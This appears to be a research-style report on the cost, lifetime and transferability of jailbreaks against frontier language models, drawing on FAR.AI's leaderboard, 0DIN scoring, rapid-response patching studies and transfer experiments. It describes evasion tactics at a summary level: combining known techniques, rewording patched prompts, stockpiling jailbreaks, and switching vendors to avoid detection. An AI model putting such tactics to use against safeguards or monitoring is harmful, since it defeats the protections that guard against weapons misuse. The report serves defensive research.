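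A jailbreak can also score high while producing poor outputs. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives 7.06 to a technique that the security company HiddenLayer had published. It worked on models from five of seven vendors, but the average quality of its successful outputs was 41%. In the nerve-agent test no model averaged more than 37%, and 0DIN asks for 70% before it pays a bounty. Under the formula, going from one vendor to five adds two points, as much as raising output quality by 67 percentage points.

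The score makes more sense for 0DIN's purpose. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that the company uses it to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. It's reasonable to deal with a report early if five vendors need to fix the problem it describes. Some harms also grow with the number of customers exposed, such as the damage to businesses that have built products on the vulnerable models.

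Reach across models matters less for a weapons project, because its victims aren't the chatbot's customers and one attacker with one account is enough. Reach still helps this attacker a little, since a technique that works on ten models lets them switch to another if one company closes their account. Such a technique is also more likely to work on the most capable model, but the score doesn't record which models are vulnerable.

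0DIN won't pay for a technique that works only on Grok, Mistral's models or Cohere's Command R, because it has found that these models too readily violate content policies. This rule makes sense for a bounty because breaking those models proves little about a technique. But an attacker who wants an answer has good reason to try them first.

### An attacker can pick the easiest model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post for its test results, predicts that an attacker refused by one model will try others until they give up, attract the attention of security staff, or find one they can jailbreak. The post concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model an attacker can reach.

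In terms of cost, if breaking model i costs c_i, the attacker pays

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

For an attacker who can choose among models, the lowest cost of breaking one matters, not the average or the highest. FAR.AI's headline figures were $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If only Google made its model as hard to break as Fable 5, the minimum across these four would stay at $58, and if only SpaceXAI did, it would rise to $278. Both companies would have to do so to raise the minimum above $14,200.

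This argument does not depend on whether a jailbreak transfers between models. Someone who finds a jailbreak on Grok can use it there, and its failure on other models makes no difference to them. 0DIN's formula would give that jailbreak the lowest possible credit for reach.

Switching between companies' models may also help an attacker avoid detection, since each company sees only the attempts on its own models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says that account bans currently provide little assurance because people can open new accounts or buy them from resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit, which would make each ban expensive for the attacker.

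### How FAR.AI tested the four models

Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 building blocks from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. One experienced red teamer built another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work.

The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five domains. Half were technical requests that didn't state a purpose, and two subject experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but made the harmful intent plain.

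Trying every jailbreak on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers tested in stages. They tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The remaining jailbreaks had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and then on at least 54 of the full 72. This probably eliminated few good jailbreaks, since one that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

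An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's subject and contained at least half of the harmful points in a rubric. In a comparison with human labels on 600 answers, the graders passed 2.3% of the answers people had marked as failures and rejected 23.6% of those marked as successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher than the number reported.

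Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red teamer did far better. Of 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok in at least one domain and 231 did on Gemini. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. This estimate also corrects for near-duplicates among the successful jailbreaks.

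| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 |

The two methods can rank domains differently. In the launch post, cyber is Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. Prices are low under both methods, but both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

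If a universal jailbreak exists among the kinds of attack FAR.AI tried, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it by combining known techniques would cost at least $14,200. Other methods can do better, as AISI's experts showed with GPT-5.6, though they had unusually good access. The more than hundredfold gap between the models therefore applies to people who combine known techniques, and it may be much smaller for experts.

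### Why biology held

The launch post says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical results contradict this, because none of the 1,500 jailbreaks met the threshold for success in biology on any of the four models, including the weakest. Biology is the threat that has worried developers longest.

The systems around the models seem to explain much of this. When Timm and colleagues sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model generated anything, but blocked none of the explosives or cyber requests at that stage. Other protections can also work, since OpenAI's system blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before generation and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted jailbreaking.

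Gleave says developers worked on biology first, and that safeguards take about a year of revision to become reliable. He also thinks the line between harmless and harmful questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge concerns ordinary manufacturing. If he is right about the first point, safeguards in other domains should catch up once developers spend similar time revising them.

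The graders may explain some of the biology result, because they missed a third of the biology answers that people had marked as successful. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. Grader error can't be the whole explanation, because ten combinations cleared the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

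If security depends on the weakest model, improving the strongest one achieves little, and the industry needs a minimum standard that every developer meets. FAR.AI proposed one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards (version 1.0), along with the leaderboard. Under this standard, no jailbreak that attackers already know or can easily build from the 67 techniques should reliably get usable help from a model in any of the five domains.

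Timm and colleagues set a standard that other companies' products already meet with publicly described defenses. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreaks, because a model that resists each technique alone may fail against several together.

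Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has a weakness that competitors have already fixed. Passing shows only that the model resisted attacks that don't adapt to its replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much.

Adaptive attacks can change which models look weakest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 closed models with single prompts and longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. According to Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are success rates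 for individual attacks, so they don't measure how many universal jailbreaks each model has.

A model's reasoning setting also affects how easily it can be jailbroken. In Cisco's test, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points, from a high of 88%. Timm and colleagues ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which generally make jailbreaking harder. An attacker who can choose a lower level may find both models even easier to jailbreak than they appear on the leaderboard.

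The biology result could also be different under more persistent attack. The AI safety startup Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

FAR.AI published version 1.0 in July 2026 and plans to revise it as attacks and defenses change. It also intends to update the leaderboard with each major model release, which will be necessary because the weakest model can change within months. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not* (2026) put Grok 4.5 at the bottom of a separate security ranking that August. In a later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third from the top.

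### A weaker model may also be less useful

One objection to FAR.AI's argument is that only the best-defended models may be able to help with the hardest parts of an attack. If so, a $58 jailbreak of a weaker model would not give an attacker that help.

But models with weak safeguards can still be highly capable. In late 2025, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* rated Gemini 3 Pro the strongest model on nearly all general benchmarks, though it trailed other leading models on safety. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, found in July that recent flagship models averaged between 38% and 53% on its capability tests, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

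These figures show that the reply doesn't hold as a general rule, but it may still hold for a particular threat. Two models with similar averages can differ greatly in how well they find software flaws or plan laboratory work. If Anthropic was right that Fable 5's underlying model was the best at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, someone who needed that level of ability could not have got it by moving to Grok.

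The leaderboard can't settle it either. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* acknowledges that the tests don't show how useful the answers would be to an attacker. The rubrics add to the problem, because Timm and colleagues took the harmful points from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. An answer could therefore pass by containing half of those points. That is a fair test of whether the safeguards failed, but it can't show that Grok or Gemini gave an attacker anything new.

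Open-weight models are also a problem for the argument, because the weakest capable model may not be among the four. If an open-weight model is good enough for an attacker's purpose, fixing Grok and Gemini won't stop that attacker. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

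### Comparing cost and capability together

The weakest-model argument and the reply to it can both be stated in one formula. Let uᵢ be the share of a project's tasks that model i can do once jailbroken, after any loss of accuracy from the jailbreak, and let T be the share the attacker needs. The attacker then pays

min cᵢ over the models with uᵢ ≥ T.

FAR.AI measured cᵢ, but whether its argument holds for a given threat depends on uᵢ and T, which it did not measure. The numbers in this table are invented to show how much uᵢ and T matter.

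| Model | Cost to jailbreak | Tasks it can do once jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | $10 | 40% |
| Closed, weak safeguards | $60 | 60% |
| Closed, strong safeguards | $15,000 | 85% |

An attacker who needs a model that can do half the tasks pays $60 to use the second model, so the safeguards on the strongest model make no difference. An attacker who needs 80% has to use the strongest model, which costs $15,000, and the second model's poor safeguards make no difference. If 35% is enough, the open-weight model will do, and neither closed model's safeguards matter.

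To fill in the table for real models, researchers would have to give the same threat-specific tasks to each model under its best known jailbreak, and to the best open-weight model. They would also have to estimate how much ability each kind of attack requires. As with capability gain, this would be much easier in cybersecurity than in biology. Gleave thinks developers are best placed to measure how much ability a jailbreak leaves intact, because they can compare the jailbroken model with an unguarded version of it.

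There is no agreed way to compare different models' safeguards against biological misuse, or to decide how much stronger those safeguards should become as models improve, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI.

Some threats have no clear threshold. A criminal looking for software flaws can profit from a mediocre model and profit more from a better one, so both weak and strong safeguards affect the damage. Gleave accepts that a jailbreak of a well-defended model can still help an attacker if the answers are better than those from models that are easier to jailbreak. The cyber severity scales use much the same comparison.

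## How long a jailbreak keeps working, and the case for fast patching

In June 2026 Anthropic said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. If so, the developer's response to a successful attack matters as much as how hard the attack was. Supporters of fast patching argue that a universal jailbreak is tolerable if the developer notices and patches it before anyone can do much with it.

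Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) set out this approach in detail in *Rapid Response*. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defenses for language models within hours of release, and that a decade of work on adversarial images had brought little progress. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block a whole class of attacks from a handful of examples. Besides responding quickly, Anthropic tries to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find.

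### From discovery to patch

After an attacker starts using a jailbreak, the developer has to detect it, confirm that it produces harmful answers, build a fix, check that the fix doesn't block too many honest users, and deploy it. The jailbreak keeps working until the fix is deployed. If detection takes seven days and the other steps take three, then even making the other steps instant would leave the jailbreak working for a week.

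Detection is also the step that depends most on luck. Peng and colleagues note that detection is faster if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to attackers', because developers can then learn about a technique from a bug bounty. An attacker may also try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to swear, and reveal it to the developer before asking for anything dangerous. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for outside reports 24 hours a day.

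How quickly a developer can build the fix depends on the safeguard. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can update a separate classifier much more often without changing the model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order. Closing an attacker's account is faster still, but the jailbreak keeps working for everyone else.

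Fast patching doesn't help once a company has released a model's weights. The company can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working for as long as the attacker has the file. Anyone running a copy can also switch off the classifiers that came with it.

### A jailbreak that lasts ten days

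Suppose a developer closes every universal jailbreak ten days after an attacker starts using it. An attacker who needs 20 written answers and knows all the questions in advance can collect the answers in a day, so the patch arrives nine days too late. If the attacker asks one question every half hour, the developer would have to close the jailbreak within two hours to limit them to about four answers.

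Another attacker needs help for 60 days, because new questions keep coming up as the work goes wrong. If each jailbreak lasts 10 days, they have to find about six in turn. In general, an attacker who needs help for D days, using jailbreaks that last L days and take H hours each to find, spends about H × D/L hours searching. At 100 hours each, the time it took to find the one universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier, six would take 600 hours. If the developer cut the lifetime to two days, the attacker would need 30 jailbreaks and 3,000 hours.

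A person who relies on published jailbreaks is worse off, because part of the ten days has passed by the time they hear of one. If they usually hear of a jailbreak halfway through the ten days, they need about 12 jailbreaks.

The attacker can reduce the burden by pausing the project while they look for the next jailbreak, which delays the work but may not ruin it. If each search takes five days, 60 days of help takes 90 days in total. They can also find several jailbreaks before starting and use them one at a time, since the developer can't spot a jailbreak in its traffic until someone uses it. The stockpile is only useful if the jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses, because a good patch for one would also block similar ones.

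Peng and colleagues likewise expect fast patching to work when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges and each failure does little harm, but they warn against relying on it alone when a single output could cause substantial harm. Biological weapons development fits the first case only if non-experts need a model's help over weeks or months. If one long session were enough, limiting a jailbreak's lifetime to ten days would offer little protection.

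Patching a jailbreak is least useful when its output stays dangerous after the jailbreak stops working. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in software vulnerability research, includes a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes reports of software flaws to vendors. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. An attacker who uses a ten-day jailbreak to find a serious flaw won't report it, so work on a fix starts only when somebody else finds the same flaw. The ten days are an assumption, because there seems to be no comparable public record of how long AI developers take to close jailbreaks.

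### The jailbreaks of 2023

The best historical evidence on jailbreak lifetimes comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by wording into 131 families. Families with fewer than nine prompts circulated for 42 days on average, and larger families for 208 days. One highly effective prompt had been online for more than 240 days.

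These figures show how long people kept sharing the prompts, not how long the prompts worked. To test whether the prompts kept working, Shen and colleagues ran 55 of them, from the 11 largest families, on OpenAI's March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best of the 55 |
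|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update made almost no difference, so a prompt that worked in March could well have kept working for eight months. Some of the 55 prompts were newer than the March and June versions, so the averages don't measure how long any particular prompt worked.

Oddly, the jailbreaks did worse in November than asking the questions directly. Many of the questions were about topics such as financial advice and political campaigning, which the model would often discuss without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak attached, it refused even to say what 1 + 1 was. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks, which would explain why the model was still as willing as before to answer the questions when asked directly.

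Success rates fell slightly less for less popular prompts. Among 129 prompts from the smaller families, the average dropped from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about, and they are more likely to miss obscure ones.

An update also doesn't stop attackers who can still choose the old version, since they can keep using the jailbreaks that work on it. Shen and colleagues tested the March version with prompts posted as late as December, so they still had access to that version after the November version came out.

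### How far a jailbreak spreads before it closes

A shorter lifetime also limits how many people learn of a jailbreak. Suppose one person finds a jailbreak and the number who know about it doubles every five days. After 10 days four people know about it, and after 60 days about 4,100 do. Real jailbreaks don't spread this regularly, but a developer who patches them early could prevent most of their use, even without stopping the person who found them.

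Jailbreaks in 2023 spread slowly enough for fast patching to matter. They usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later, so a typical jailbreak with a ten-day life would have stopped working before it got there. Members of the original forum would still have had access to it, and the largest subreddit for jailbreaks had more than 12,000 members.

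Some groups deliberately slowed the spread of their prompts. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found messages asking people to keep such prompts off public platforms so that they would escape detection. Fast patching is therefore most effective against the copying of public jailbreaks, which Anthropic considers the most likely route to misuse. It protects much less against a small group that keeps a good technique to itself.

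### The exact prompt and the weakness behind it

A developer can block a prompt without fixing the weakness it exploits. Shen and colleagues tested this by making light, automatic changes to the wording of the prompts that OpenAI's November 2023 update had blocked. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. It typically took fewer than ten rewordings to exceed the patched rate. So the update mostly stopped the exact prompts, but many of the ideas behind them still worked when reworded. This supports the assumption that Timm and colleagues made when they rebuilt known techniques in fresh wording, at least for a model of that period.

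Peng and colleagues asked whether a patch could close the weakness as well. They used six published attack strategies, including Crescendo, against three models, each with a classifier that checked incoming prompts. They gave the defense one or a few successful examples of each strategy, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on variants it hadn't seen, such as the same strategy with a different encoding.

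In the defense that worked best, another language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each observed strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and ordinary prompts. After one observed example per strategy, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the unseen variants, with a minimal increase in refusals of harmless requests. Across both sets, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time when the classifier was trained on the imitations, compared with 12% when it was trained only on the original examples.

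A simpler defense, which filtered out text matching patterns written by a language model, also did very well against attacks of the same kind but noticeably worse against the variants. This may be because the patterns matched the attacks' wording, while the retrained classifier had learned something closer to the technique.

A 93.6% reduction in success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. An attack that worked half the time before the patch would still work 3.2% of the time, so 22 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.968²² ≈ 0.51). Monitoring therefore has to catch attacks that the patch doesn't block.

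The test conditions also favored the defense. The researchers chose the jailbreak variants in advance, while a real attacker would look at what the new classifier blocks and work around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the defense works might design attacks against it. Their test also starts after the developer has spotted a successful jailbreak, so it measures how well a patch works but not how long detection takes.

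### Keeping a detector current

Jailbreaks also change when nobody is trying to beat a particular patch. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data, and it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

They then had the detector label each week's new prompts and retrained it on those labels. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless prompt in a thousand wrongly flagged. It did as well as having people label every prompt. The method worked because the universal jailbreaks in the data changed gradually, so each week's detector could recognize most of the next week's attacks.

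Self-labeling fails when a completely new kind of attack appears, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake. For these cases Piet and colleagues built a slower check, which separates the suspected jailbreak from its original request, attaches it to other requests known to be harmful, and tests whether a model answers them. This is a small test of request breadth, so the breadth that makes a universal jailbreak useful to an attacker also helps the developer identify it, while the check would tend to miss a narrow jailbreak.

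The check caught automatically generated attacks that the self-labeling detector missed, but it also wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, or about 10,000 per million. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new threats, not to retrain classifiers automatically. Their data covered only single prompts written by people, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the attacks they tested.

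### Old attacks on newer models

More recent work mostly finds that published jailbreaks become less effective over time. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the harmful question. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, although some large models were exceptions. This comparison can't separate the effect of deliberate patches from that of other differences between the models, or show how long a method kept working.

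*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities (2026)* covers 28 jailbreaks for Claude models, but most of these jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest attackers can already get past deployed safeguards with almost no loss of model ability, according to the paper. So attackers limited to older techniques may find a system much harder to jailbreak than attackers who can develop new ones.

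The industry group MLCommons tests models against a fixed set of attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe responses, averaged over all the models, rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, much as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. Yet Timm and colleagues had used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write their grading rubrics, so a model that resists a fixed set of attacks can still be jailbroken by others. New combinations of old techniques also still cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

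### Why Anthropic keeps 30 days of data

A developer can't patch a jailbreak it hasn't noticed, and some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each might look like an ordinary failed request. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless until someone compares many requests. Anthropic therefore required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and similarly capable models. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that the company also hoped to use the data to reduce false positives.

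The rule mainly affected organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, because Anthropic already retained conversations from its consumer plans. By default, no employee can read the retained data. A small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each viewing goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

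Anthropic admitted in June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks, hospitals and law firms often have rules about who may hold or see their information, and many found it hard to use a model on these terms. In September, Anthropic responded with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention.

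The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day data retention was still the default in November 2026, including for the new Fable 5.2, and the real-time classifiers still apply to customers exempt from retention. CX Today also reports that OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring frontier models without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

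Even a large bank's traffic needs monitoring, because attackers sometimes steal a company's login details, and an exemption for trusted customers also covers anyone who gets into their accounts. Anthropic says such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal behavior.

The new system could also slow down patching. Its warnings go to the customer's own staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. That suits a bank looking for a stolen password. But if the warning concerns a new jailbreak, the bank can close the account and only Anthropic can retrain the classifier. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would get the examples it needs for that.

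Thirty days is also short compared with the projects that fast patching is supposed to stop. In the 60-day example, Anthropic would never hold more than half of the attacker's requests at once, unless an automated system flagged the earlier ones before the company deleted them.

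## Do jailbreaks transfer between models?

After one company patches a jailbreak, an attacker can still try it on another company's model. Researchers have reported success rates from zero to nearly 100% for such transfers, partly because they test different things. A prompt written for one model often fails on another, even when the same method can produce a new prompt that works there.

### The suffixes of 2023

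The best-known evidence for transfer comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used software to search for a suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string, that would make a model comply with any harmful request before it. They tuned each suffix on 25 requests and, for the transfer tests, on two or four small open models at once.

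"Universal" meant that one suffix worked on many requests. A suffix tuned on the open model Vicuna-7B worked on 98 of 100 requests that weren't used in tuning, and one tuned on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84. The requests ranged from cybercrime to misinformation, so these figures don't separate generalization across requests from generalization across harm domains. "Transferable" meant that a suffix also worked on models it hadn't been tuned on.

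To measure transfer, Zou and colleagues tried 388 new requests on five closed models:

| Model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, so it doesn't measure a single universal jailbreak. PaLM 2 also had eight tries at each request. The fourth suffix, which joined the other three together, worked 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 24.2% on GPT-4 and 14.4% on PaLM 2. By a 75% threshold like FAR.AI's, it would have been universal on GPT-3.5 but on none of the other four models.

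Jailbreaks could clearly transfer between models in 2023, when a suffix built on small open models raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 complied with harmful requests from about 2% to 47%. But success varied widely between target models. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models used to build them, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

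### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) built new suffixes with the same method and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful answers, so that a model that already answered some harmful requests wouldn't count as jailbroken. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

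The developers of the models that resisted had used preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had only been fine-tuned on example answers were much easier to jailbreak, even though some of them refused plain harmful requests almost as consistently. In tests on five datasets, a suffix that worked on these weaker models for the requests used to build it usually worked for new requests too, so a suffix could work on many different requests and still not transfer to other models.

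Meade and colleagues object to the claim that the method reliably produces suffixes that work on most other models, but they don't think their results contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they point out that OpenAI could have patched its models without saying so.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 paper, reports suffixes that transfer better than earlier ones. They worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo 86% of the time, on GPT-4 36% and on GPT-4o 22%. These rates are respectable for closed models, but they fall with each newer model.

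Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attack methods. They developed prompts on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, then tested the same prompts on three open models. Average success ranged from about 4% for the worst method to 43% for the best.

They also ran each method from scratch on ten models. The method that transferred best succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them and at most 5% on the four better-defended ones, which were o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. Which models were more robust also depended on the method. A different method succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Qwen2.5-Max, although Claude was more robust on average.

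Xu and colleagues found that prompts from some methods worked more often on a new model than on the one they were developed on. They think this happens when the original model has stronger safeguards, because a prompt that nearly works on a well-protected model may easily work on a poorly protected one. The ratio they use to show this can mislead because it can be high even when the prompts rarely work. One method's success rate on the new models averaged 2.6 times its rate on the originals, but was still only 11%.

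### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict transfer. (They later retitled the paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.) They applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

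They sampled ten answers to each prompt, and a language model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They used the ten scores in two ways:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

A prompt that gets one perfect answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1. Strength measures how thoroughly the prompt disables the safeguards, and success measures the worst outcome in ten tries.

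Angell and colleagues' second measure compares how two models represent inputs. A model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts it processes in similar ways get similar lists. The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others with the most similar lists, called its neighbors. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbor pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbors for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

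The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The pattern was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This measure is the chance that a prompt that broke the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that didn't, which is different from a transfer rate. If, of the 10,329 prompts, only the ten strongest on the first model broke the second, the measure would be perfect even though almost nothing had transferred. It also averages the two directions, which hides cases where prompts transfer from model A to model B but not from B to A. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports such one-way transfer among open models.

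### Training one model on another's harmless answers

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause, such as similar models having had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tested whether making models more similar increases transfer. They trained one model, the student, on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards, but used none of the other model's responses to harmful requests.

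In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors per 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had learned from. This was true of both the published jailbreaks and new ones built against the student, whatever cutoff the researchers used for "strong". They report the size of the improvement only in graphs.

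The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't prove that similarity caused the transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer of the model. Training on another model's answers may also pass on behaviors that the neighbor score doesn't capture.

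Whatever the mechanism, the result is a problem for developers. Even if a company's model refuses every harmful request, its ordinary answers can help an attacker build a stand-in for it. The result also fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT.

### Two models made the same way

If similar models share jailbreaks, two models with the same design, data and safety training should share nearly all of them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of one billion parameters each. They began with 75 runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, with three runs on each of 25 datasets. They then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

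For each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse. They then checked how closely these rates matched between models, correcting for random variation in the answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably work on one and also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
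| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

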